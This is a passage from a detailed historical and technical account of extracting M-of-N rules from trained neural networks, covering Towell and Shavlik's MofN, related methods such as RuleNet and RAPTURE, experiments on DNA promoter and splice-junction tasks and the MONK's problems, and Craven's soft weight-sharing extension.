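| 2 | **10.2** | **13.7** | **17.2** | **20.7** |
| 3 | **15.3** | **18.8** | **22.3** | **25.8** |
| 4 | **20.4** | **23.9** | **27.4** | **30.9** |

The simplified rules come from the cases where the total exceeds 10 but would not if either count were one lower. There are three:

- A if 2 of {B, C, D, E}
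- A if 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}
- A if X and Y and Z

Together they are equivalent to the weighted rule. Written as conjunctive rules, they would become 6, 12 and 1 rules, or 19 in all.

Simplification removes the need for arithmetic but hides how close some cases are to the bias. Two antecedents from the heavier cluster exceed the bias by only 0.2. If the bias were 10.3 instead of 10, two would no longer be enough, and the first rule would split into "3 of {B, C, D, E}" and "2 of {B, C, D, E} and 1 of {X, Y, Z}".

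The 1991 version of the method left rules with several sufficient combinations in weighted form. Towell and colleagues published one such rule that year, with a weight of 6.1 for each of {B, C, E}, a weight of 3.2 for each of {A, D, F, G}, and a threshold of 10. The later procedure would rewrite it as three rules, "2 of {B, C, E}", "1 of {B, C, E} and 2 of {A, D, F, G}", and "A and D and F and G". Towell and colleagues considered even unsimplified weighted rules much easier to understand than the network.

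The limit of five determines whether to keep one complicated rule or replace it with several simple ones. With two positively weighted clusters, simplification produces at most one rule for each possible count in the smaller cluster, so it can exceed the limit only if both clusters have at least five members. With three or more clusters, the number of rules can grow much faster.

Sometimes the limit leaves a simple rule in a complicated form. Suppose a unit has five links of weight 2.0, five of weight 2.3, and a bias of 9.9. The gap of 0.3 is just large enough to keep the two clusters apart. Any five inputs total at least 10.0 and any four total at most 9.2, so the unit computes a plain 5-of-10 rule. But simplification has to treat the clusters separately, so it finds six combinations, such as five from one cluster, or four from that cluster and one from the other. Six is over the limit,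 so MofN would keep the weighted rule. A larger stopping distance would solve this, but it would also merge weights whose differences matter.

### When averaging changes the unit

Even differences smaller than 0.25 can matter if a unit's weighted input comes close to its bias. For example, a unit might have weights of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 on its links from P, Q and R, and a bias of 4.15. MofN puts all three links in one cluster and gives each a weight of 2.1.

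| Inputs on | Original weighted input | Original unit | Averaged weighted input | Averaged unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one | at most 2.2 | off | 2.1 | off |
| P and Q | 4.1 | off | 4.2 | on |
| P and R | 4.2 | on | 4.2 | on |
| Q and R | 4.3 | on | 4.2 | on |
| all three | 6.3 | on | 6.3 | on |

The original unit requires R and at least one of P and Q. After averaging, the unit computes "2 of {P, Q, R}", which also fires when P and Q are true without R. This is an error of commission, in which the rule fires when the original unit is off. In an error of omission, the rule fails to fire when the original unit is on.

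Changing the bias cannot restore the original behaviour while all three weights are equal. If retraining raises the bias above 4.2, the rule becomes "P and Q and R", which removes the error of commission but introduces two errors of omission, for P with R and for Q with R. If the bias falls below 2.1, any one input is enough and there are four errors of commission. The rule that retraining produces depends on how often each pattern occurs in the training examples.

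The same is true of larger units. Averaging gives all input patterns with the same number of active links in each cluster the same weighted input, which is the mean of their original weighted inputs. If the original unit was on for all of these patterns, the mean must be above the bias, so the averaged unit is on too. Likewise, if the original unit was off for all of them, the averaged unit is off. Averaging therefore causes errors only where the original unit responded differently to patterns with the same counts. The averaged unit responds the same way to all those patterns, so it must differ from the original unit on some of them, whatever its bias.

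### What retraining the biases can repair

Retraining works better on errors caused by deleting clusters. In the DNA tasks, for example, four input units represent each position in the sequence, one for each nucleotide, and exactly one of them is on. If a unit has a weight of 0.4 on all four links from one position and 0.8 on all four links from another, these links add 0.4 and 0.8 to its weighted input whatever the sequence is.

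Now suppose the unit's weighted input exceeds the bias by at least 1.0 in every training example for which the unit is on, and by exactly 1.0 in some. Removing either cluster alone leaves the unit on, so the heuristic marks neither as necessary and the program deletes both. The weighted input then falls by 1.2, and the unit switches off in the examples where it had exceeded the bias by less than 1.2. Lowering the bias by 1.2 corrects all of these errors of omission.

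Deleted links rarely contribute a constant amount. If their contribution varies from one example to the next, a new bias can make up for its typical size but not for the variation. Towell and Shavlik considered retraining necessary because the network's error rate could be significantly higher after the first three steps than at the end of training. In their 1991 paper, they also wrote that retraining was meant to adjust the network to the assumption that units are either on or off, which explains the steeper activation curve.

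Backpropagation adjusts the biases to fit the correct classes of the training examples rather than the original network's outputs. Retraining therefore optimizes for accuracy, and improves fidelity only to the extent that the original network was right. A new bias that corrects one of the network's mistakes raises accuracy but lowers fidelity.

### How long MofN takes

Towell and Shavlik estimated the running time in terms of the number $u$ of units, the average number $\ell$ of links into a unit, and the number $n$ of training examples.

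| Part of the algorithm | Running time |
|---|---|
| Clustering | $O(u\,\ell^2)$ |
| Elimination | $O(n\,u\,\ell)$ |
| Retraining the biases | no precise bound |
| Each of the other steps | $O(u\,\ell)$ |

For a unit with 228 links, $\ell^2$ is about 52,000, whereas an exhaustive search would have to consider $2^{228}$ subsets.

Retraining has no precise bound because it uses backpropagation. Judd proved in 1988 that training some simple classes of network is NP-complete, so no fast method can handle every case unless P = NP. Hinton had suggested that in practice backpropagation usually takes time proportional to $(u\,\ell)^3$. On this basis, Towell and Shavlik described MofN's running time as approximately cubic in the number of links per unit, compared with exponential for SUBSET.

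Retraining the biases is also much easier than the original training, because the network usually has less than a tenth as many links by then and only the biases can change. If the cubic estimate held exactly, a tenfold reduction in links alone would cut the training time by a factor of 1,000.

These estimates seem to assume that the weights fall into a few clusters. To eliminate clusters by arithmetic or simplify a rule, the program has to consider combinations of counts. A cluster of size $c$ has $c+1$ possible counts, so the number of combinations is the product of these values across all clusters. The next table shows the effect for a unit with twenty links.

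| Clusters | Links in each | Combinations of counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 121 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,296 |
| 10 | 2 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

If no two weights are similar, each link is its own cluster and a plain scan is as large as the subset search. A program can avoid part of this work, for instance by abandoning combinations that cannot succeed, as SUBSET does. Still, MofN is fast mainly because knowledge-based networks start out with nearly all their weights at one of three values.

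### A method with only two groups

Clayton McMillan, Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky at the University of Colorado developed a related method at about the same time. In *The Connectionist Scientist Game* (1991), they compared learning to scientific work, in which people form, test and refine hypotheses. Their program extracts rules from a network's weights as explicit hypotheses, puts the rules back into the network, and continues training. Towell and Shavlik considered this method similar to MofN, except that it allows only two groups of weights, one with a large positive value and one at zero.

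The same three researchers gave the details for RuleNet, a network that learns to rewrite strings of four symbols, in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*. A typical rule might swap the first two symbols if the first belongs to one category and the third to another. The network learns both the categories and the rules, and each rule has its own unit for testing its condition.

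To turn such a unit into a readable condition, the program compares its weights with a set of templates. In each template, the relevant links all have the same weight $\varphi$ and the others have weight zero. The bias is $0.5\varphi$ for a single condition or an "or" of two conditions, and $1.5\varphi$ for an "and" of two. For each template, the program uses least squares to find the $\varphi$ that best fits the learned weights. It then replaces those weights with the closest template. McMillan and colleagues call this step projection.

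For example, suppose a condition unit has weights of 3.8, 0.3, 4.4 and 0.1 and a bias of 6.0. The best "and" template for the two large weights has $\varphi$ at about 4.05, which implies a bias of about 6.07. Its squared differences from the learned values add up to about 0.3. The best "or" template for the same two weights has a bias of about 2.5, and its squared differences add up to about 14. The program therefore classifies the unit as an "and" of the first and third conditions.

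RuleNet starts with one rule, trains for 500 to 5,000 passes through the examples, projects the weights, and adds another rule. It repeats this cycle until the rules cover the training set. Constraints during training keep the weights near the templates; for instance, the weights into a condition unit cannot be negative.

McMillan and colleagues tested RuleNet on 14 training sets that they had generated from known rules. When a run ended with rules that covered the whole training set, they were virtually always the original rules, and otherwise they were equivalent to them. On four of the rule sets, RuleNet also processed every test string correctly, while a standard network with one hidden layer got between 7% and 35% right. The test strongly favoured RuleNet, because the data came from exactly the kind of rules it can represent. In a less artificial task, RuleNet had to identify the role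 of each noun in a sentence, such as whether "rock" in "The rock broke the window" is the agent or the instrument. It learned six rules from 152 sentences and was correct on 84% of 1,307 test sentences.

Allowing only two groups greatly reduces the number of possible rules. Towell and Shavlik thought this useful for many problems but possibly too restrictive for real ones. Their seven-link unit would lose nothing, because its small weights could just as well be zero. In the two-cluster example, the weights of 5.1 and 3.5 both matter. A two-group method could treat the smaller weights as zero, which gives "2 of {B, C, D, E}" and misses 17 of the 105 input patterns that switch the unit on. Putting all seven links in one group, with an average weight of about 4.4, works better. The resulting rule, "3 of 7", misses only the 6 patterns in which exactly two of B, C, D and E are on and X, Y and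 Z are all off. A more serious restriction is the lack of a negative group, which leaves no direct way to express an antecedent such as "not H".

RuleNet has an advantage over MofN because it resumes training after each projection, so its weights can change again if the extracted rules were wrong. MofN alters the weights only once, at the end, and can then adjust only the biases. Towell and Shavlik planned a similar change to their own algorithm, alternating ordinary training with clustering. They expected this to keep the network's rules readable throughout training. A later method, optimal template matching, applied templates to M-of-N rules in general.

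## Tests on DNA and on artificial problems, 1991 to 1993

To compare MofN with SUBSET and other ways of refining rules, Towell and Shavlik needed problems with both labelled examples and a roughly correct domain theory. Few real problems had both. They used two from molecular biology, and in 1993 they added two artificial problems for which they knew the correct rules.

### Promoters and splice junctions

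DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide: A, G, T and C. In the promoter task, the program takes 57 consecutive nucleotides and predicts whether they contain a promoter. Biologists number the positions from the point where copying of the gene would begin, so the sequences run from −50 to +7, with no position 0. There are 106 examples, and half of them contain promoters.

The 53 promoters came from a published compilation. Towell and Shavlik made the 53 counterexamples by cutting random pieces from one fragment of viral DNA, about 1,500 nucleotides long. RNA polymerase, the protein that binds to promoters, does not bind to this fragment, so they believed it contained no promoters. The 53 pieces, each 57 nucleotides long, total 3,021 nucleotides, about twice the length of the fragment, so many must overlap. Counterexamples used for testing therefore shared stretches of DNA with those used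 for training, though usually at different positions.

The domain theory has 14 rules. A sequence is a promoter if it has "contact" and "conformation". Contact requires two binding regions, minus35 and minus10, and conformation describes the twist of the DNA that lines them up. Minus35, minus10 and conformation have four rules each, and each rule lists nucleotides that must all be present. For instance, one rule for minus35 requires T, T, G, A and C at positions −36 to −32.

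These patterns are consensus sequences, which list the most common nucleotide at each position, but none of these nucleotides occurs in every promoter. Three of those in the minus10 patterns each have a probability of about 0.85. If they were independent, all three would occur in only 61% of promoters. The rules require many more than three matches, so they recognise none of the 53 promoters.

Splice junctions are the places where a cell cuts superfluous stretches, called introns, out of the genetic message before making a protein. The stretches it keeps are called exons. Each example has 60 nucleotides, and the program must decide whether the centre is an exon/intron boundary, an intron/exon boundary or neither. Half of the examples are "neither". Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, who introduced the task, noted that many other places in DNA resemble the standard patterns for a junction, so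 the patterns alone do not reliably identify one.

The domain theory for splice junctions, which came from biology textbooks, is also too strict. It finds 40% of the intron/exon boundaries and 3% of the exon/intron boundaries. Its overall accuracy is 61%, so it must classify nearly all of the "neither" examples correctly.

| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples used | 106 | 1,000 of 3,190 |
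| Nucleotides in each | 57 | 60 |
| Classes | 2 | 3 |
| Starting rules | 14 | 21 |
| Accuracy of the starting rules | 50% | 61% |

### Training and competitors

Towell and Shavlik used tenfold cross-validation. They divided the examples into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and rotated until each part had served as the test set. They repeated this procedure ten times with different divisions. In their 1991 paper, they had used eleven repetitions and set aside one of the nine training parts to decide when to stop training.

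In the 1993 experiments, training stopped when every output was within 0.2 of its target, when the network had seen every example 500 times, or when five passes had brought no improvement. After each example, the program multiplied every weight by 0.99999, because Hinton had suggested that such decay makes networks easier to interpret. Over 500 passes, a weight that received no other changes would keep about 62% of its size on the promoter task, which had about 95 training examples, and about 1% on the splice-junction task, which had 900. Links that a network does not need therefore tend to shrink, which makes them easier for MofN to eliminate.

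Besides SUBSET and the trained network itself, the comparison included three programs that never use a neural network:

- EITHER, by Dirk Ourston and Raymond Mooney, edits the domain theory directly, adding and deleting rules and antecedents to fit the training examples.
- C4.5, by Ross Quinlan, learns decision trees from the examples alone and converts them into rules.
- LINUS, by Džeroski and Lavrač, gives C4.5 extra features, which record whether each conclusion in the domain theory is true of the example.

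### Accuracy

Towell and Shavlik plotted the error rates as bars without printing the numbers, but they reported which differences were statistically significant. The table compares each competitor's accuracy on test examples with that of MofN's rules.

| Competitor | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| SUBSET | significantly worse | significantly worse |
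| C4.5 | significantly worse | no significant difference |
| LINUS | significantly worse | no significant difference |
| EITHER | significantly worse | could not run |

EITHER could not run on splice junctions because it does not accept rules with negated antecedents. On promoters, EITHER and SUBSET were about equally accurate on the test examples. EITHER classified every training example correctly but did much worse on the test examples. SUBSET's rules were poor even on the training examples, where they were only marginally more accurate than on the test examples.

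The promoter results support MofN, but the stated confidence of at least 99% is probably too high. All ten repetitions reuse the same 106 sequences, so the results are not independent, and one sequence accounts for nearly one percentage point of accuracy. The EITHER figures also came from Ourston's thesis rather than from a run on the same divisions of the data.

The splice-junction results are less favourable to MofN. C4.5's rules were as accurate as MofN's, although C4.5 used no domain theory and no network. Towell and Shavlik wrote that extraction has little value if the rules lose the network's accuracy advantage over symbolic methods. With 900 training examples, the network had no measurable advantage on this task. Someone who only wanted accurate rules could have used C4.5 alone.

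### Agreement with the network

Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity on the training examples, giving separate figures for those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong.

| Task | Method | Overall agreement | Agreement where the network is right | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
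| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |

SUBSET's figure for splice junctions is 87% in the article's text but 86% in its table, which makes no practical difference. The 99% overall agreement for MofN on promoters is a more serious problem. Overall agreement is a weighted average of the two figures to its right, so it must lie between 10% and 98%, and at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The SUBSET row for the same task implies that the networks misclassified between 3% and 6% of the training examples. At that error rate, MofN's conditional figures would give an overall agreement of about 94%.

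The last column matters most to someone who wants to use the rules to investigate the network's mistakes. Suppose the splice-junction network is wrong on 30 of 1,000 training examples, which is consistent with the table. MofN's rules would then compare with it as follows:

| | Rules agree with network | Rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Network right (970) | 921 | 49 |
| Network wrong (30) | 9 | 21 |

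The rules agree with the network on 93% of examples overall, but they reproduce only 9 of its 30 errors, so an auditor who studied the rules would miss the other 21. The rules also make 49 errors on examples that the network classifies correctly, so most of the errors that an auditor could find by testing the rules would not be the network's.

On the promoter task, the rules repeated only one in ten of the network's errors. The task has two classes, so the rules classified the other nine in ten correctly. This helps if the rules are used as a classifier, but it makes them a less accurate description of the network. It probably happens partly because MofN retrains the biases on the correct answers.

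The last column is based on few cases. If the promoter networks were wrong on 3% to 6% of about 95 training examples, each network made only three to six errors. All the figures come from training examples, where a network makes fewer mistakes than elsewhere, so they do not show how often the rules would match the network on new sequences.

### Size of the rule sets

SUBSET's rule sets were too large to fit on the article's chart. For promoters, SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents, about 4.9 per rule. For splice junctions, it extracted 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents, about 2.9 per rule. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the original domain theories and about the same number of antecedents.

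The counts somewhat understate the complexity of MofN's rules. Towell and Shavlik counted the rules before simplification, which can turn one weighted rule into as many as five and repeat antecedents among them. They acknowledged that the figures "blithely ignore" this. The counts also make no allowance for weighted antecedents being harder to read than plain ones.

The average MofN rule was slightly longer than the average SUBSET rule and had more negated antecedents, which psychologists had found harder to evaluate. EITHER, C4.5 and LINUS produced shorter rules than both MofN and SUBSET. Towell and Shavlik considered the rules from both extraction methods well within the limits of what people can hold in mind, citing George Miller's 1956 paper on those limits. But nine or ten rules of moderate length are far easier to understand than 322.

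### Reading the promoter rules

For a closer look, Towell and Shavlik trained a network on all 106 sequences and printed the nine rules that MofN extracted. One says that a promoter needs both minus10 and minus35, and each region has four rules of its own. One of the minus35 rules adds up three terms and fires if the total exceeds 10:

- 4.0 for each match with T, T, G, A, T at positions −36 to −32
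- 1.5 for each match with T, C, C at positions −34 to −32
- −1.5 for each match with A or G, G, A, G, G at positions −36 to −32

The first line is the main pattern. The second gives partial credit for some substitutes, and the third penalises others. Nucleotides on none of the lines count for nothing. The rule is easier to follow as a table with one row per position:

| Position | A | C | G | T |
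|---|---|---|---|---|
| −36 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| −35 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| −34 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| −33 | 4.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| −32 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 |

Biologists already used such tables, called weight matrices, and Towell and Shavlik pointed out that their rules could take this form. The sequence TTGCA scores 4.0 + 4.0 + 4.0 + 1.5 + 0 = 13.5, so the rule fires. AGGAT also has three matches with the main pattern, but two penalties reduce its score to 9.

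Three matches with the main pattern are enough unless the other two positions both carry penalties. Two matches are enough only if at least two other positions earn partial credit and none carries a penalty. The rule therefore fires for 105 of the 1,024 possible combinations of five nucleotides. The simpler rule "3 of {T at −36, T at −35, G at −34, A at −33, T at −32}" fires for 106, and the two rules differ on only 27 combinations. The weighted rule thus closely approximates a readable M-of-N rule, but finding that simpler rule takes a good deal of arithmetic.

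All four of the original minus35 rules required C at position −32, but this rule adds 4.0 for T and only 1.5 for C. The difference could be a real feature of promoters or chance in a sample of 53 examples, and the rule alone is not enough to tell which. Another extracted rule is identical to one of the originals and still requires C.

A rule for minus10 looks simpler because it has no weights. It requires two of {C at −12, A at −11, T at −7}, and none of {A or G at −12; C, G or T at −11; C or G at −7}. Towell and Shavlik explained that T at −7 is strong evidence for the region, and that a C or G there rules it out. But the second condition also excludes every nucleotide at −11 except A. An antecedent that seems to be one of three interchangeable ones is in fact compulsory. Working through all 64 combinations of the three nucleotides leaves only three that satisfy the rule:

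| −12 | −11 | −7 |
|---|---|---|
| C | A | A |
| C | A | T |
| T | A | T |

Towell and Shavlik called the extracted rules "somewhat murky" but vastly more comprehensible than the network's 3,000 links. Both judgements seem fair, though the weighted rules are murkier than "somewhat" suggests. They relied on their own reading and reported no test with biologists. They also printed SUBSET rules for comparison, but to make that list short enough to publish, they limited the search so severely that the rules' accuracy on test examples fell to 75%.

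Both rule sets show that the network had learned to ignore conformation. EITHER also dropped the conformation rules, and LINUS seldom used them, so MofN was not the cause. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that nucleotides outside the two binding regions matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggests. This evidence is limited because each discarded rule required an exact match with a particular pattern. The results show that those patterns do not help classify these 106 sequences, but the shape of the DNA could still matter in ways the patterns did not capture.

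### Why extracted rules can beat the network

In the abstract of his thesis, Towell called it surprising that the extracted rules were often more accurate on new examples than the network they came from. Towell and Shavlik proposed that extraction reduces overfitting. A network with thousands of links can fit weak, accidental patterns in its training examples, and MofN removes many of the links that carry them. Greater expressive power does not explain the improvement, because networks can express anything that M-of-N rules can.

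The best evidence for this explanation from the DNA tasks came from a change in the training method. In early tests, Towell and Shavlik found that the rules were significantly more accurate than the networks on both tasks. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the differences were no longer significant. This also limits the practical benefit of extraction, since the rules were more accurate than badly trained networks but only about as accurate as well-trained ones.

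They also found that accuracy fell less between training and test examples for MofN's rules than for the networks. This is weaker evidence, because SUBSET's rules also had a small gap but were inaccurate on both sets. A third argument relied on earlier work on pruning, in which deleting parts of ordinary networks sometimes improved their accuracy on new data. MofN does more than prune, since it also averages weights and retrains biases. The DNA experiments did not test these steps separately, so it is unclear which of them reduced the overfitting.

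### RAPTURE and other ways to refine rules

Towell and Shavlik offered two explanations for MofN's advantage over EITHER on promoters. First, a network can adjust a rule in small steps, whereas a program that edits rules directly has to add or remove whole antecedents. Second, M-of-N rules may suit the problem, because a promoter works if enough bonds form between the DNA and the protein, and it does not matter much which ones.

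Mooney's group at the University of Texas tested programs that partly separate these two explanations. One of them, RAPTURE, gives each rule a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the rule's conditions support its conclusion. Evidence accumulates, because factors $x$ and $y$ in favour of the same conclusion combine to $x + y - xy$. If each rule has a factor of 0.3, two rules give 0.51 and three give about 0.66. A sequence can therefore lack some of the expected nucleotides and still qualify, as with an M-of-N rule.

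RAPTURE turns the rules into a network, trains the certainty factors with a version of backpropagation, and adds new rules if training alone is not enough. Every link in the network is still a rule with a certainty factor, so the program needs no extraction step. Mooney reports in *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement* that RAPTURE was significantly more accurate than EITHER on promoters, and that its rule base was simpler and slightly more accurate than KBANN's. The developers made this comparison themselves, on the same 106 examples. If they measured simplicity against KBANN's whole network, the result is also weak evidence of how RAPTURE's rule base compares with MofN's much smaller rule sets.

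Another of the group's programs, NEITHER, is a faster redesign of EITHER that edits rules directly and can write M-of-N rules. Mooney compared versions with and without M-of-N rules, averaging results over 25 runs. The version without them performed relatively poorly, as did EITHER and the decision-tree program ID3. The version with them was about as accurate as RAPTURE and KBANN, and its rule base was even simpler than RAPTURE's.

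NEITHER does not use a network or make small adjustments to weights, so its success favours the second explanation. On promoters, much of MofN's advantage probably came from the form of its rules, and a program could write rules in that form without first training a network.

### The MONK's problems

The DNA tasks could not show whether MofN finds the correct rules, because nobody knew exactly what those were. Towell and Shavlik therefore tested MofN on the MONK's problems, which Sebastian Thrun and colleagues had used in 1991 to compare 25 learning algorithms. The examples are imaginary figures with six features: head shape, body shape, whether the figure smiles, what it holds, jacket colour, and whether it wears a tie. There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 432 possible cases, few enough to test a rule on all of them.

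In the first problem, a figure is a "monk" if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. Four short conjunctive rules express this. In the second, a figure is a monk if exactly two of these six conditions hold: round head, round body, smiling, holding a sword, red jacket, wearing a tie.

The second concept is awkward to express in conjunctive rules because it takes 15 of them, one for each way to choose the two conditions that hold. Each rule needs six antecedents, two for the conditions that hold and four for those that do not. An M-of-N language needs only one rule with two clauses, "2 of the six" and "not 3 of the six".

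The problem also needs more than one unit. A single unit would have to be on for every case with two matches and off for every case with one or three. The average weighted input for two matches would then exceed the bias, while the averages for one and three would not. This is impossible because the average for two matches is halfway between those for one and three. A network can solve the problem with one unit for "at least two" and another for "at least three".

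The 25 algorithms found the second problem much harder:

| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 124 | 169 |
| Algorithms that got all 432 cases right | 9 of 23 | 4 of 25 |
| Average accuracy | 88.8% | 76.3% |

The average on the second problem is less impressive than it looks. Only 142 of the 432 cases are monks, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 67% of the time.

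#### Starting from a corrupted theory

Towell and Shavlik asked how much data is needed to recover the correct rules from a slightly wrong theory. They damaged every rule of the correct theory by deleting antecedents, adding useless ones, or replacing necessary ones with useless ones. For the first problem, they also negated antecedents. For the second, they changed the count, replacing "exactly two" with another exact number or with "N or more". This produced 5 variants of the first theory and 15 of the second.

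For each variant, they built a network from the damaged theory, trained it on a small part of the 432 cases, and extracted rules with both methods. They then tested the network and both rule sets on every case. If any of the three made a mistake, they started again with a slightly larger training set, until all three made no mistakes or no cases were left to add. They repeated this 25 times and recorded how many examples each method needed.

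For seven variants of the second problem, the network could not learn its training examples. This happened when the theory had one useless antecedent in place of a necessary one, when it required exactly four or exactly five matches, and when it accepted "N or more". (Taken literally, this list covers at least eight variants, so the description or the count must be slightly wrong.) Towell and Shavlik left these cases out of their charts and noted that both extraction methods rarely found the concept when the network had not learned it.

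Towell and Shavlik were moderately surprised, because the damage was not severe and they had hoped that a network built from a slightly wrong domain theory would do about as well as one without a theory. Ordinary networks reliably learned the first problem from 39% of the cases and the second from 47%, so a slightly wrong theory could be worse than none. Towell and Shavlik blamed local minima, settings of the weights that no small change can improve. The results for the "N or more" theories may have a simpler explanation. If KBANN turned such a theory into a single counting unit, no amount of training could have enabled the network to represent "exactly two".

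#### How often the methods recovered the rules

In 12 of the 13 variants that the networks could learn, MofN's rules classified every case correctly after fewer examples than the network needed. For the first problem, MofN recovered the original rules in four of the five variants and added several useless antecedents in the fifth. For the second, it found exactly the right rules whenever it learned the concept.

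SUBSET's results were erratic. On most variants it needed more examples than either MofN or the network, but on several it needed fewer than the network, and on one it needed fewer than MofN. In one variant of the first problem it never found a correct rule set, even though the network reliably learned the concept from half of the cases. That problem has a solution with four conjunctive rules, which should have suited SUBSET.

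These results support the overfitting explanation better than the DNA tasks do. When MofN's rules classified all 432 cases correctly and the network did not, the network had still classified all its training examples correctly. Towell and Shavlik traced its remaining errors to links with small weights, which reflected accidental patterns in the training set. MofN deletes such links. SUBSET does not explicitly prune the network, and it usually needed more data.

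The test was also close to ideal for MofN, because the examples contained no errors, the damaged theories were nearly right, and the second concept is itself an M-of-N rule. The results show that MofN can recover a rule of the right form from a network that has learned it, but they don't show that it will find good rules in every network.

### Limits that the authors acknowledged

Towell and Shavlik were cautious about how far their results would generalise. MofN required a knowledge-based network, so it could not yet be used where no domain theory existed. The program gave no warning if training changed the meaning of a unit, and they thought it should at least flag such rules for review. They also said they were not completely satisfied with how readable the rules were.

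Towell and Shavlik's main reservation was about their choice of tasks. Both real tasks involved sequences, and such problems often have an M-of-N character, so MofN may be "ideally suited" to them. Both domain theories were also too strict, and Towell had found that KBANN works slightly better with theories that err in this way. Towell and Shavlik concluded that only tests on a broader range of datasets could establish whether the method was general.

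## Ordinary networks and querying, 1993 to 1996

Most people who trained neural networks had no domain theory, so they used ordinary networks. Standard training does not specifically push their weights into the clusters that MofN relies on. According to Craven, Towell reported in 1991 that MofN did not extract small sets of accurate rules from such networks.

Mark Craven, then a doctoral student of Shavlik's, worked on two ways around this. In 1993 he and Shavlik changed the training so that the weights would cluster. By 1996 they had developed Trepan, a method that does not use the weights.

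### Soft weight-sharing

Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, combined MofN with soft weight-sharing, a training method that pulls similar weights closer together. Nowlan and Hinton had invented the method for a different purpose, to make networks more accurate on new examples. In *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, they tested it on a network that had to tell whether a ten-bit pattern had shifted one place left or right. With only 100 training examples, plain backpropagation gave 67.3% accuracy on test patterns, and soft weight-sharing gave 97.1%.

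The method adds a penalty for complicated sets of weights, and treats a set as simple if its weights bunch around a few values. In Craven's version, training minimises

$$C = \lambda E - \sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(w_i)$$

Here $E$ is the usual error on the training examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts relative to the penalty. The penalty models the weights as a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves). Curve $j$ has a mean $\mu_j$, a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and a mixing proportion $\pi_j$, the share of the weights it accounts for. Its height at weight $w_i$ is $p_j(w_i)$. The penalty is small when most weights lie near the middle of a tall, narrow curve. Training adjusts the curves and the weights at the same time.

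The penalty pulls each weight towards the means of the curves with a total force of

$$\sum_j r_j(w_i)\,\frac{\mu_j-w_i}{\sigma_j^2} \qquad\text{where}\qquad r_j(w_i)=\frac{\pi_j\,p_j(w_i)}{\sum_k \pi_k\,p_k(w_i)}$$

The factor $r_j(w_i)$ is the probability that weight $w_i$ belongs to curve $j$. Suppose a unit has two curves with equal mixing proportions and means of 0 and 3. The table shows the pull on three weights, where a minus sign means a pull towards 0.

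| Weight | Pull when both $\sigma = 1$ | Pull when both $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.36 | −2.0 |
| 1.4 | −0.12 | −2.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.45 | 4.0 |

While the curves are wide, their pull on the weights is weak, and the training error can still move a weight from one group to the other. As the curves narrow, weights become less able to switch groups.

The weights do not always form tight clusters. In Nowlan and Hinton's other test, predicting the number of sunspots, the final distribution of weights was close to a mixture of one narrow and one broad curve, both centred on zero. A broad curve pulls weights only weakly towards its centre, so large weights can stay scattered, which would not help MofN.

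Standard soft weight-sharing fits one set of curves to the whole network. MofN clusters the links into one unit at a time, so matching weights across different units does not help it. Craven therefore gave each hidden and output unit its own set of five curves for the links into it. After training, the six steps of MofN run as before. Craven called the combination MofN-sws.

### Stressed syllables and promoters

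Craven tested MofN-sws on two tasks in which networks were known to do better than decision trees. NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg introduced in 1987, is the task of turning English text into its pronunciation. Craven used only the stress part. The network receives seven letters and classifies the middle one. A vowel has primary, secondary or no stress, while a consonant has the label "left" or "right", depending on whether the main vowel of its syllable is to its left or right. The 1,000 most common English words supplied 5,438 examples.

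The other task was promoter recognition, with 468 examples instead of the 106 in Towell and Shavlik's tests, and with no domain theory.

Craven used tenfold cross-validation on both tasks. Within each training set, he used a further round of cross-validation to choose the number of hidden units (0, 5, 10, 15 or 20) and then the value of $\lambda$. For promoters, he extracted rules only for the positive class and classified any example they didn't cover as a non-promoter. On NETtalk, an example may match rules for several of the five classes or for none, so he checked the classes in a fixed order and added a default class for examples that matched no rule.

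| | NETtalk accuracy | Promoter accuracy | NETtalk rules | NETtalk literals | Promoter rules | Promoter literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 87.0% | 92.1% | | | | |
| MofN-sws | 83.0% | 88.9% | 17.5 | 661.9 | 8.2 | 119.6 |
| C4.5 rules | 79.9% | 86.5% | 233.5 | 466.5 | 23.2 | 47.3 |

The extracted rules were significantly more accurate than C4.5's on both tasks. They were significantly less accurate than the network on NETtalk, but the gap of about three points on promoters was not significant. In Towell and Shavlik's experiments with knowledge-based networks, MofN's rules had not been significantly less accurate than the networks on either DNA task.

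Craven described the rules as reasonably concise, which is hard to accept for NETtalk, where the average MofN-sws rule has 38 literals, compared with two for C4.5. Some of those 38 may refer to unnamed hidden units. C4.5's 233 short rules are not easy to follow either, but each is at least about letters.

#### Ordinary training worked nearly as well

Craven then ran the same extraction on networks trained without soft weight-sharing. On promoters, the rules were essentially as accurate and as long as before. On NETtalk, they were 83.1% accurate, against 83.0% with soft weight-sharing, and there were slightly fewer of them (16.0 instead of 17.5). The only clear difference was that the rules from ordinary training had about 108 more literals (724.5).

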